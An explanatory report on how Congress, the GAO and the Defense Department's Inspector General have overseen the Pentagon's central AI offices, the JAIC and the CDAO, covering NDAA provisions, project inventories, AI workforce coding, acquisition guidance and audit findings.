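# Oversight of the Pentagon's AI offices by Congress, the GAO and the Inspector General

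## What are the JAIC and the CDAO, and what has Congress required of them?

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the central artificial intelligence office of the US Department of Defense (DOD) from 2018 to 2022. Its successor is the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, which refers to both the official and the office). The central office supplies shared data and tools and tries to coordinate the department's AI work, but neither the JAIC nor the CDAO has run all of it. The Army, the Navy, the Air Force and other parts of the department buy and build many systems of their own.

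Congress defines that job mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checks how the department carries it out. So does the department's Inspector General (IG), an internal watchdog that is independent by law. Critics repeatedly say that the department adopts AI slowly, leaves responsibility for it unclear, and keeps poor track of its AI projects. The complaint about responsibility stems from how the department built these offices and from what Congress did and did not give them.

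Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan set up the JAIC in June 2018 and placed it under the Chief Information Officer, who oversees the department's networks and information technology. Other units did related work. A Chief Data Officer set data policy, the Defense Digital Service brought in software engineers to fix urgent problems, and Advana, a repository and analytics platform, pooled data from across the department. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a memo creating the CDAO to bring these units and the JAIC together. The new office began work on February 1, 2022, reporting to the Deputy Secretary. Its charter, the directive meant to define its duties and authority, fell behind schedule.

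The second reorganization came in August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees the development of new military technology. One argument for the move is that it put the AI office beside the research organizations that produce much of what it fields. But the CDAO now reports to one of several under secretaries, each with a narrower area of responsibility, instead of to the deputy secretary, who is the department's second-ranking official and can resolve disputes between services.

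### How the oversight works

A provision of an NDAA is law and binds the department. The committees that write the bill also publish reports with it, and the instructions in those reports, known as report language, are not law. The department usually follows them anyway, because the same committees will write next year's bill. Report language is also easier to pass, because an instruction that both chambers have included does not have to survive the negotiation over the final bill, as the Association of Old Crows' *Senate Moves FY 2027 NDAA Forward Amid Larger Uncertainty* (2026) notes about an item on electronic warfare training.

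GAO and the IG can obtain records and publish what they find, but neither can order the department to change anything. GAO keeps a recommendation open until it judges that the department's action meets the recommendation's intent, though it sometimes closes one that the department never carried out. It can also ask Congress to direct action, as it did in 2026. The IG calls a recommendation unresolved until it and the department agree on adequate action. It then calls the recommendation resolved, even if the problem has not been fixed, and closes it only after verifying the work.

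### The laws from fiscal 2019 to fiscal 2024

Congress's requirements build on section 238 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018, two months after the JAIC opened. It required the Secretary of Defense to name a senior official with principal responsibility for coordinating the department's work on AI, and it required that official to write a strategic plan for developing AI and putting it into operational use. It also gave the Secretary a year to define AI for the department.

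Congress wrote its own broad definition of AI into the section. It covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, systems that learn from experience, and software that solves problems requiring human-like perception or planning. Because the definition is so broad, anyone who must list the department's AI has to decide whether to include an older autopilot or a target-recognition program. The section's central verb is "coordinate", and it gave the senior official no command over what the services built or bought.

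In section 260 of the fiscal 2020 act, Congress next required a report on the JAIC twice a year through 2023, covering its mission, initiatives and investments. The reports let the committees regularly track a new and fast-growing office, but the provision did not strengthen the JAIC's position in disputes with the military services.

Congress went further in section 232 of the fiscal 2021 act, which took the JAIC out of the Chief Information Officer's chain and made the Deputy Secretary responsible for it. Access to the Deputy Secretary mattered because the JAIC depended on other people's data and programs. If a service refused a request, the JAIC could now take the matter to someone senior to both sides. The CDAO inherited this arrangement in 2022 and lost it in August 2025.

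In Section 808 of the same act, Congress gave the JAIC's director authority to award up to $75 million a year in new contracts, expiring on October 1, 2025. The JAIC had previously relied on other organizations to sign its contracts and had to wait its turn, so the new authority let it buy faster. The authority covered only the JAIC's own purchases and did not affect the military services' far larger programs.

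In section 226 of the fiscal 2022 act, Congress required the Secretary to review where AI and digital technology could serve the department's platforms, processes and operations, and then to set performance objectives, with metrics, for adopting them. Without such objectives, nobody can test the complaint that adoption is slow. Congress let the department choose both the objectives and the metrics.

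By the time of the fiscal 2024 act, the CDAO had replaced the JAIC. In section 1521, Congress established a CDAO Governing Council of senior officials from across the department, led by the CDAO, to oversee policy on the responsible and coordinated use of data and AI. The council gives the CDAO a standing forum and an agenda, but it works by agreement, and members who disagree keep their own budgets and chains of command. The section's provision on data was stronger, confirming the CDAO's authority to access and control, on the Secretary's behalf, data that any component of the department collects or uses. This power reaches further into the services than any other in these acts, because AI programs depend on data, but it does not include the power to decide which AI a service may field.

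### The fiscal 2026 act

Congress passed the fiscal 2026 act in December 2025, four months after the CDAO's move, but the act contains little clear response to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) covers five sections under the heading of AI, none of which restores the CDAO's reporting line to the Deputy Secretary. Congress gave the CDAO the lead on the most demanding of the new tasks, so it did not treat the office as diminished.

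That task is in section 1533, which requires a cross-functional team (a temporary group drawn from several offices) to assess and oversee AI models. *The NDAA*, a legal commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), sets out the team's membership and duties. The CDAO leads the team. Its members include chief information officers, the chief AI officers of the combatant commands, the officials who run acquisition for each service, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. This arrangement is odd because the CDAO has reported to that Under Secretary since August 2025, and so leads a team that includes the CDAO's own superior.

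The team must write a standard framework for assessing the models the department already uses, with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and checks against the department's ethical principles. It must also write guidelines for judging models the department is considering buying, set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use, and create processes for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI.

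Basumallik and colleagues see it as a weakness that Congress left "governance structures" and use-based risk undefined and set no thresholds for performance. They accept that fixed thresholds in a statute would become outdated, but think Congress could at least have listed what the team must consider. They also worry about the schedule, because the framework is not due until June 2027 and the first assessments not until January 2028, while developers release new frontier models many times a year. President Trump's national security memorandum of June 5, 2026 later gave the department only 120 days to revise its procurement so that it can bring in the most advanced models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how that review would fit with the team's guidelines. If the department revises its procurement rules first, the team may have to assess models against a standard that is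 not in the contracts.

The required assessments also cover only "major" AI systems, which the act limits to those with at least 500 users in the department each year. It excludes systems still in research or testing that have not gone into operational use. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have only a handful of users. A targeting tool used in one headquarters could fall below the threshold even though an office assistant with thousands of users would meet it.

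Section 1535 looks further ahead. It creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare the department for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match human experts across most fields. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it together, and the CDAO is one member among many. By January 31, 2027 the committee must send Congress a report containing:

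- a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI, and for reducing its risks;
- a forecast of the models and supporting technologies that could lead to AGI;
- an analysis of what such systems would do to military operations, training and resources;
- a strategy for oversight, with guardrails to keep appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse;
- an assessment of where adversaries' AI is heading, with options for countering the threats.

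The act gives the committee a large mandate but no dedicated staff or budget, and requires it to meet at least once every three months. It might meet only three or four times before its report is due, and Basumallik and colleagues expect its busy principals to be tempted to delegate the work to people with less power to settle disagreements. As of June 30, 2026, they had found no public sign that the department had set up the committee by the April 1 deadline. This is weak evidence that it missed the deadline, since the department does not have to announce the committee. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days. Pressure of that kind may matter more than the statute, particularly in the eleven months between the report and the committee's end, for which Congress has set no further deliverable.

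Section 1534 adds a task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try AI tools without affecting operational systems. Basumallik and colleagues say the CDAO is responsible for the task force, while the Congressional Research Service says the Secretary is. The aim is to speed adoption by letting people with little technical skill practice. Basumallik and colleagues list deadlines for the three sections that run to the end of the decade.

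| Date | Section | What falls due |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | 1534 and 1535 | Department sets up the sandbox task force and the AI Futures Steering Committee |
| June 1, 2026 | 1533 | Department sets up the model assessment team |
| August 1, 2026 | 1534 | Task force briefs the defense committees on its goals |
| January 1, 2027 | 1533 | Department names leads for specialized areas |
| January 31, 2027 | 1535 | Steering committee reports to Congress |
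| June 1, 2027 | 1533 | Team completes the assessment framework and governance structure |
| December 31, 2027 | 1535 | Steering committee ends |
| January 1, 2028 | 1533 | Department completes assessments of its major AI systems |
| January 1, 2030 | 1534 | Sandbox task force ends |
| December 31, 2030 | 1533 | Assessment team ends |

Section 1533 should help Congress follow all this, because it requires the department to brief the defense committees within 30 days of the team's main milestones, starting with its creation. The steering committee has no similar briefing requirement.

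Congress also used the act to make some funding conditional. Section 1509 limits spending on Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the department's long effort to connect sensors and commanders across the services, until the Secretary supplies a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress. This is a stronger penalty than the department usually faces for missing a report, and the Congressional Research Service describes nothing similar in the sections on the assessment team, the sandboxes or the steering committee.

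### The fiscal 2027 bill

The House rejected the first set of terms for debating the next act on June 30, 2026, and passed the bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran. The House had also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed voter identification measure that Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass. In the Senate, a motion to move toward debate had failed on July 14 by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) also attributes that defeat to Democrats' objections to the war.

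The House and Senate had still not agreed on a text in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill that the House had passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The act is normally late. Since fiscal 1977, it has been enacted an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began on October 1, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill's provisions remain proposals until the President signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

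The most ambitious proposal for the CDAO came from Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would rewrite section 238 so that the CDAO leads the department's AI activities and prepares it for AGI. The CDAO would define tiers of AGI, run war games on the crises AGI might cause and draw up response plans. A dedicated cell would track China's progress. The CDAO would also have to assess whether the department should build AGI itself, in a central and highly secure project.

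The reporting clauses matter more for the history of oversight. Within 180 days the CDAO would have to give Congress measurable benchmarks for every duty in the section, and later reports would have to explain each missed benchmark. The Secretary would have to assess the CDAO's performance since 2018 and identify "specific deficiencies" in its structure, staff, coordination and operational impact, a phrase that presupposes there are some. The amendment would not change the CDAO's place in the hierarchy. It would have the CDAO work "in coordination with" the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering on countermeasures, as if the two were separate offices of similar standing.

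With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of requests from an advocacy group that supports veterans in Congress, also proposed in March that the CDAO's responsibilities include the threats posed by AGI. Harrigan's amendment was a submission to the House Rules Committee, which decides what the full House may vote on, and a submission carries no legal weight. The committee allowed 320 amendments to the floor. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its own bill lists nothing comparable among the AI provisions.

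The Senate committee has different priorities. Its bill would write the department's review process for autonomous weapons into law, with standards for human judgment and a central store of incident reports. It would also require a department-wide system for deploying AI agents and security standards for those agents. Another provision would create an Under Secretary for Cyber, Information, and Networks, who would also serve as Chief Information Officer. If that provision becomes law, the CDAO will have to deal with one more higher-ranking official, who will be responsible for the networks its tools run on.

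Meanwhile, the committees keep giving the CDAO smaller jobs. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, a set of amendments for its June 2026 session, includes a briefing from the CDAO on how the department buys commercial weather data. The committee's corresponding set from 2025, *CITI EN BLOC one*, has the CDAO survey the department's work on the preferences and tendencies of AI systems. Together, these requests take up the time of an office that also has to write the assessment framework.

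### Whether the CDAO has power over the services

Congress has mostly given the JAIC and the CDAO duties to coordinate and report, rather than power to stop the services' AI programs, move their money or keep their systems out of use. The exceptions are the 2021 buying authority, which covered only the JAIC's own contracts, and the authority over data, which extends to the services.

Congress has given the head of US Cyber Command some control over the budget for cyber forces, and in section 1542 of the fiscal 2026 act it extended the yearly review of that arrangement to cover investments in AI. Congress has not given the CDAO comparable control over what the services spend on AI.

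One reason for the restraint is that the services have their own legal duty to train and equip their forces, and they know better than a central office what a submarine crew or an artillery unit needs. Another is that a CDAO with a veto could become one more approval in a department that already moves slowly, which would aggravate the complaint about adoption. But the restraint also weakens accountability. When Congress asks why a service's AI program is late or missing from a list, the CDAO can truthfully answer that it asked for the information and that the program belongs to the service.

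Section 1533 could give the CDAO more control over the services, because the CDAO's team must create a process for approving uses of AI. If the CDAO grants the approvals, a service will for the first time have to persuade the central office, and the Under Secretary above it, before fielding a system. The CDAO will gain little control if the team instead writes rules under which each service approves its own uses.

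## Does the department know what AI it has, who works on it and how to buy it?

The CDAO needs to know how the services use AI before it can judge those uses. It also needs to know which staff can build and test AI, and the services need to know how to buy it. GAO has reviewed all three since 2022 and found that the department had an incomplete list of AI projects, could not count its AI workforce, and had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. The department accepted most of GAO's recommendations but has responded to many of them with further plans.

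### The list of AI projects

Congress asked for the list in December 2020, in a statement accompanying that year's spending law, because members were worried about poor coordination among the department's many AI programs. It gave the JAIC's director 120 days to supply an inventory of all AI activities, including each one's place in the budget, current and planned funding, and industry or university partners. The Inspector General had also called for a central project list in 2020.

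Two GAO reviews from 2022, both with the main title *Artificial Intelligence*, describe what the JAIC produced. For the February report, on AI for weapon systems, auditors interviewed officials from more than 20 parts of the department. For the March report, on strategy and management, they compared the list with federal standards for internal control and surveyed 39 defense organizations about how they define and track AI.

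The JAIC started work in January 2021 and delivered the list in April. It analyzed the department's unclassified budget documents for research and development and for procurement, and sorted the results into core AI, AI-enabled and AI-enabling activities, as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, had recommended. GAO left the definitions of these categories and most of the method out of its public report because the department considered them sensitive. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the JAIC decided whether to list a program with a little AI in it.

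The list had 685 entries, which GAO broke down by service and by the type of budget account that paid for them.

| Part of the department | Research and development | Procurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force and Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other organizations | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| All | 602 | 83 | 685 |

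About 88 percent of the entries on the list came from research and development budgets. GAO took this as support for officials' statements that most of the department's AI was still in development. But the JAIC had left out everything funded from operations and maintenance accounts, which cover current operations, so AI already in daily use was less likely to appear. GAO could clearly match projects on the list to only 17 of the department's 88 major weapon systems.

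The JAIC also left out all classified work. It said that computers could not yet read the budget documents for classified programs or for operations and maintenance, and it could not estimate how many activities were missing. It also could not supply the funding figures that Congress had requested, because AI is usually one part of a larger program and the budget documents do not show what that part costs.

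The list was still a clear improvement. Only 135 of the 685 entries had appeared in the President's information technology budget for fiscal 2021, whose reporting rules exempt many investments inside weapon systems. But GAO found in its survey that defense organizations had no consistent way to define or track AI.

For the second phase, the JAIC planned a database on Advana that would add the missing work and costs. GAO objected that nobody had planned the whole job. The contractor's October 2021 roadmap gave delivery dates but not how long the tasks would take, and it ran only to that December, although the JAIC expected to keep refining the database for two or three years. The official in charge of the inventory told GAO that Congress might receive incomplete information again. GAO recommended a high-level plan covering all the requirements, activities and milestones, and the department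 agreed.

### What GAO accepted as a fix

The department eventually produced such a plan for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. After President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, OMB asked the department how it would capture its AI investments. The department's answer included a roadmap with durations and estimated completion dates, so GAO closed the recommendation.

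Closing the recommendation was consistent with GAO's request, which was for a plan. But GAO did not find that the department had finished the inventory, added the classified work or calculated the cost. A reader who sees the inventory recommendation marked "Closed – Implemented" could easily assume that the department had done so.

GAO made seven recommendations in March 2022, and the department agreed with all of them. GAO has closed six, leaving open the one on the roles and responsibilities of the organizations involved.

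| What GAO recommended | What led GAO to close it |
|---|---|
| Include all the elements of a comprehensive strategy in future AI strategies | A new AI strategy in November 2023 |
| Set a procedure for reviewing the AI strategy | Guidance in March 2024 that provides for a yearly review |
| Plan the AI inventory | The roadmap sent to OMB |
| Define outcomes and performance indicators | Outcomes in the 2023 strategy and a process for developing indicators in the 2024 guidance |
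| Plan the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for building AI | A roadmap, and other tools that replaced the platform |
| Set common terms for AI | A memo on terminology in September 2023 |

Some of these fixes do not fully answer GAO's original criticism. In 2022 GAO found that none of the nine AI strategies and plans it checked fully described the money needed or the risks. It closed the resulting recommendation because the 2023 strategy included four principles from GAO's accountability framework, which "overlap with" the elements of a comprehensive strategy. It closed the recommendation on performance indicators because there was a process for developing them, although that process does not itself supply the adoption metrics that Congress had required in the fiscal 2022 act.

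The Joint Common Foundation had 100 users and seven projects in July 2021. The department later merged the foundation's main parts into Advana and then stopped supporting the foundation. GAO accepted the CDAO's statement that people across the department had adopted the replacements.

### Why the counts do not match

Later counts do not show whether the department's AI has grown. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO worked from a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities at the department. This figure can't be compared directly with the JAIC's 685, because the JAIC counted budget accounts that included some AI. One account could cover several systems, and one system could draw on several accounts. The classified list may also include work that the JAIC had to leave out. GAO used the list to choose purchases for closer study and did not present it as a full inventory.

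Civilian agencies count a different unit, the "use case", which is a specific purpose for which an agency uses or plans to use AI. Most agencies must publish a list of their use cases every year, but the department is exempt. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the lists include everything from ideas an agency has only just written down to systems it has retired. Eleven other agencies reported 1,110 use cases in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. FedScoop reported a government-wide total of about 3,600 for 2025, which also excludes the Department of Defense.

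Even these figures depend on definitions. The Department of Energy and NASA both reported fewer AI uses in 2024, and their officials attributed the drop to clearer instructions on what counts as research and development. Comparing a count of the Pentagon's own use cases with the 685 accounts of 2021 would therefore be a poor way to measure growth.

The exemption also makes outside scrutiny harder. When GAO chose AI purchases for its 2026 review, it could find civilian ones in public inventories, but for military ones it had to ask officials for the classified list, which researchers and journalists cannot do. The department has good reason to keep some of its AI secret, but it could maintain a complete, unpublished list for itself and Congress.

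### Counting the AI workforce

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded in 2021 that the shortage of people with digital skills was the government's greatest obstacle to buying, building and fielding AI. The department has several ways to attract such people. For example, the Air Force repays up to $30,000 in student loans in return for three years' service. But the department cannot say how large its shortage is. The House Armed Services Committee requested GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023), for which auditors examined the department's plans and interviewed officials from the services and six organizations that do AI work. The auditors found that the department had described its AI jobs but had not identified the people who do them.

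The missing step is "coding". The department has defined five AI work roles, each with its own tasks, required skills and three-digit code:

- AI and machine learning specialists (623) design and modify AI tools.
- Test and evaluation specialists (672) check that the tools work and are secure.
- Risk and ethics specialists (733) assess technical and social risks.
- Adoption specialists (753) help people use AI.
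- Innovation leaders (902) set an organization's plans and policy for AI.

Staff code a position by entering the number for its type of work in the department's workforce data systems. Once they have coded every position, the department can find those that require AI testing by searching for that work's code, 672. Until then, it cannot compare the AI staff it has with the staff it needs.

Existing job categories are a poor way to count the department's AI staff. The department classifies most civilians by occupational series, such as computer science, set by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. When the JAIC surveyed civilians who said they did AI work, about a quarter of the 93 who replied were operations researchers, and others included computer scientists and meteorologists. The survey was too small to represent the whole department, but it suggests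 that counting computer scientists would miss many AI staff and include people who never work on AI.

Some organizations in the department have their own ways of identifying people with AI skills. Managers at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency can search personnel records for AI-related skills, and the Air Force has six markers for enlisted personnel with AI training or experience. These help managers find suitable people, but the department cannot add the results together because each organization records something different.

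The department adopted the five roles in September 2022. When GAO reported in December 2023, the CDAO had told other offices what they might need to do but had not assigned the work or set a timetable. CDAO officials said they wanted to wait for OPM, which the law required to create or update an occupational series for AI. OPM had decided against a separate series and was preparing guidance instead. GAO replied that OPM would probably finish long before the department could, so there was no reason to wait. Also, the department's data systems could already accept the codes.

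GAO also noted that the CDAO had the authority to assign these tasks to other parts of the department, so the office's limited power over the services' programs and budgets does little to explain this delay.

GAO recommended that the CDAO assign the work and set a timeline. It also recommended that the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness align the department's staffing plan with its broader strategy and use consistent terms for AI staff. The department partly agreed. It argued that GAO had confused work roles with occupational series, and it wanted the first two recommendations to name the Under Secretary as a coordinating office. GAO answered that the department had not explained the supposed confusion and that the CDAO could already consult the Under Secretary, but it removed specific examples from the recommendations so that the department could decide which steps remained.

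In August 2024 the department said it would finish coding the positions by September 2026, four years after adopting the codes, and complete the related guidance and appointments by the end of March 2027. It added that it needed more money to do this. In August 2026, a month before the coding deadline, GAO still listed all three recommendations as open. In its latest entry, GAO recorded no new information from the department as of September 2025. GAO considered the third recommendation partly addressed because a newer staffing plan included trial programs for hiring AI talent, but the department still used overlapping terms such as "innovation workforce" and "digital talent".

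### Why AI is hard to buy and field

Machine learning systems learn from examples instead of following fixed instructions like ordinary software, so a buyer needs suitable data and a lot of computing power as well as code. In its February 2022 weapons report, GAO gave the example of a system that recognizes submarines in video. Developers must train it on many labeled images and check its answers. Research officials told GAO that when a weapons office says it has data, the data are typically raw and unlabeled, and so unusable for training.

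AI models need monitoring after delivery. For example, a model that predicts repairs for vehicles in the desert may do worse in another climate. Older weapons may also lack the space or electrical power for the computers that AI needs. When an Air Force laboratory wanted to install AI on the U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, the program office said there was no processing space. Laboratory staff inspected the aircraft themselves and found one obsolete computing area they could use.

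The department designed its traditional purchasing process for hardware, and the process moves slowly from stage to stage. Promising research can also stall because acquisition offices want more mature technology than the laboratories will fund. These problems help explain slow adoption. But officials from the JAIC and the Defense Digital Service warned against rushing out a basic first version of AI for combat, as developers often do with ordinary software, because AI can behave unexpectedly once in use. GAO made no recommendations in this report and judged the department's remedies too new to assess.

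### Guidance for buyers

For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a June report on acquisition, auditors asked 13 companies with AI expertise how they acquire it. The companies worked in defense, banking, health care and other fields. GAO identified 31 factors that they considered and grouped them into five categories:

- **Need:** whether AI suits the problem and whether staff have the skills to work with it.
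- **Business case:** whether to build or buy, whether clean data are available, and what the system will cost.
- **Contract:** how to avoid dependence on one vendor and secure rights to data and intellectual property.
- **Testing:** whether the vendor can prove the concept, and how much failure is tolerable.
- **Future use:** whether the system can adapt and whether the organization is ready for it.

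Four of the 13 companies said they use contract terms such as escrow clauses, which give them access to a model's source code if the vendor goes bankrupt. Two said they do not always tell vendors how they will measure performance during a trial, which should make it harder for a vendor to tailor a demonstration to the test. The 13 companies do not represent industry as a whole, and three of them build all their AI themselves.

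GAO then looked for similar advice in the department's rules and found no department-wide guidance on buying AI. The office of the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment had been adapting its software purchasing process for AI. The department had created the CDAO to bring its AI work together, but an official in the Under Secretary's office said this change had paused the purchasing work until the CDAO had a clear plan. The CDAO had no timeline either.

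Buyers relied on informal help instead. The CDAO's online marketplace, Tradewind, offered templates and advice on data rights, and the Air Force had written a guidebook with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These resources covered some of the same points the companies did, but nobody had to follow them. An Army official told GAO that, without guidance, Army commands could approach purchases as they saw fit. Marine Corps officials said they looked to the other services for lessons.

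GAO argued that guidance would make purchases more consistent and reduce the risk of wasting money. It showed that guidance was missing but did not cite a purchase that had failed as a result. It recommended that the CDAO write department-wide guidance and that the Army, the Navy and the Air Force each then write their own. In earlier work on cybersecurity, GAO had found that some buyers act on department policy only after their own service has issued instructions. The department agreed with all four recommendations.

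In April 2026 GAO still listed the four recommendations as open, but its entries dated from about late 2023 and may not reflect later work. According to those entries, the department planned to publish a formal instruction on buying AI by September 2024. The services had tied their own guidance to the CDAO's new AI strategy, which came out in November 2023. The Navy expected to update its guidance within 90 days of the strategy, the Air Force expected to finish by January 2026, and the Army gave no date.

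In July 2025 the department signed "other transaction" agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Such agreements fall outside the usual federal contracting rules. They can attract companies that rarely sell to the government, but GAO warns that they risk reducing accountability and transparency.

For the same 2026 report, GAO studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies, four of them purchases by the department, and analyzed 44 contracts and agreements. None of the agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, and officials said their policies did not require it. A year earlier, OMB had told agencies to use an online repository to share what they learned.

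The Federal Emergency Management Agency provides a civilian example of such a lesson. It bought AI to assess disaster damage but could not share the results with state partners because it had not secured the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. A military buyer could easily make the same mistake with an ally or another service. GAO recommended that the Defense Department require its officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, and the department agreed. The CDAO could add those lessons to the purchasing guidance, which would then draw on the department's own experience as well as that of private companies.

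## What has the Inspector General found at the JAIC and the CDAO?

The department's Inspector General warned in 2020, two years before GAO did, that nobody had a reliable list of its AI projects. The IG has since published two more reviews of the central AI office, one in 2024 on its overdue charter and one in 2026 on Advana, the data platform it runs. In 2020 and 2024, the IG found that the office had not finished writing the rules it was responsible for. In 2026, it found that the CDAO had not fully applied existing rules to Advana, partly because the CDAO thought they did not suit such a large platform.

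### The missing framework of 2020

In April 2019 the IG began looking for gaps in how the department governed and protected its AI, and in the ownership of the resulting data and technology. The auditors soon learned that the department had no overall framework to examine, because each service and agency was coordinating its own projects, so they changed their objective. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) assessed the JAIC's progress on a framework and how well six projects protected their data.

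The JAIC had taken few steps by March 2020. Its officials said they had lacked the authority to coordinate AI across the department until October 2019, when the Deputy Secretary named the JAIC's director the senior AI official Congress had called for in the fiscal 2019 act. Until then, they had focused on hiring permanent staff, starting projects in disaster relief and predictive maintenance, and preparing ethical principles. The late appointment explains part of the delay, but the JAIC also missed the March 2020 deadline, set with the appointment, for a governance structure.

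The IG wanted the framework to start with a definition of AI, which the department should have adopted by August 2019. Auditors asked five organizations for their definitions, and each gave a different one. The Army's required a system that learns on its own. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which adapts existing technology to new military uses, defined AI as "the rapid use of broad information to inform analytic decision making", which is broad enough to include work done without AI. Even people working on the same project disagreed. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager counted a missile project as AI because it used autonomous technology and algorithms, while the project's own manager said that it followed preset flight formations and was not AI.

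These disagreements affected the count of projects. The department's cost assessment office had listed 456 AI projects, but the list was almost a year old when the auditors received it. The auditors found that some of the projects had ended and judged the list too unreliable to use as a count. They then asked the department's organizations directly and arrived at 446 projects as of April 2019. But when they began choosing projects to visit from this new list, they had to reject some because the work did not meet Congress's definition of AI.

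Without a good list, the services could not easily tell when they were working on the same problem. The Marine Corps, for example, was developing a tool to identify marines at risk of suicide while the Army was using data analytics for suicide prevention. The IG suggested they could develop one tool together. The JAIC had also not started building a shared repository for data and tools, although it was supposed to under the department's 2018 AI strategy.

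The Chief Information Officer (CIO), who oversaw the JAIC at the time, answered the IG's seven recommendations for the framework.

| What the IG recommended | What the CIO offered | Status in June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A standard definition of AI, updated at least yearly | To keep the definition in the 2018 strategy | Unresolved |
| A security classification guide for AI data | A guide for data that the JAIC produced or modified | Unresolved |
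| A baseline inventory of AI projects | The 2019 list, refined during the audit | Resolved |
| A process for tracking and checking projects | A twice-yearly review of all AI projects | Resolved |
| A central repository for data and tools | The Joint Common Foundation | Resolved |
| Legal and privacy standards | Operating procedures, because cases differ too much for one standard | Resolved |
| A strategy for finding similar projects and working together | More staff and the twice-yearly review | Resolved |

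On the definition, the CIO cited a study that the JAIC had commissioned from the RAND Corporation, a research organization. The study concluded that a single definition would not help the department identify its AI investments, because the technology changes too fast. The IG disagreed, saying that the department needed one to account for its projects, and pointed out that neither the CIO nor the JAIC had told the rest of the department to use the 2018 definition. As a compromise, the Navy and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, suggested a definition with tiers for different kinds of AI. That would have addressed RAND's objection better than either side's position, and the IG accepted that a single definition could be too broad.

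The IG and the CIO also disagreed over a classification guide, which tells staff which information is secret and how to mark it. An Army engineer told the auditors that without one it was hard to know when public data used to build AI became department data that needed protection. The CIO planned a guide limited to the JAIC's own data, but Congress had asked for guidance covering all of the department's AI activities, so the IG left the recommendation unresolved.

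The CDAO issued common terms for AI in 2023, but in late 2024 the IG was still waiting for a formal instruction defining the most important ones. The IG had accepted the Joint Common Foundation as the central repository, but it did not last.

### Security at six AI projects

The auditors visited one project in each of the four services and two run by contractors, and found security weaknesses at all six. Most were failures of ordinary computer security. Some sites did not enforce strong passwords, review users' network activity, or make idle computers lock. Others had poor control over physical access to the equipment. At one site, staff had left the master key to a server room on a desk.

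Six projects cannot represent the whole department, and some of them held little worth stealing. Army and Air Force staff said their data was already public. The IG replied that the projects might take in sensitive data later. That risk is a good reason to secure them early, but the reply weakens the IG's warning that attackers could have stolen some of the country's most valuable AI technology.

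The Army and the Air Force agreed with the recommendations but mostly pointed to existing rules. The Air Force promised a memo reminding officials to follow them. The auditors had found people ignoring those rules, so a reminder alone was unlikely to be enough. The Navy disputed the finding on physical security and did not respond to its five recommendations. In May 2025, the DoD Inspector General still listed three of the audit's recommendations as open. One asked the services to enforce multifactor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity in more than one way.

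### The overdue charter

Incomplete policy also narrowed the IG's next review. DefenseScoop (2024) reported in March that the IG would assess the CDAO's strategy and policy and how the office bought and developed AI. The IG then found the policy so incomplete that it dropped the part on buying and developing AI. The resulting report, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), mentions acquisition in its full title but does not assess it.

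Deputy Secretary Hicks had told the CDAO and the department's administration office to issue the charter by June 1, 2022. In June 2024 the charter and the instruction for carrying it out were still drafts. Officials blamed the delay on the number of offices they had to consult and a shortage of staff to publish policy. An official in the administration office called the charter "key" because it would resolve questions from Congress, GAO and the department itself about who does what.

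The IG found that more than 60 directives, memos and other authoritative documents still assigned duties to the four organizations merged into the CDAO in 2022. The drafts would cancel or absorb only six of them. An official looking up who was responsible for a data policy could therefore find the name of an office that had not existed for two years.

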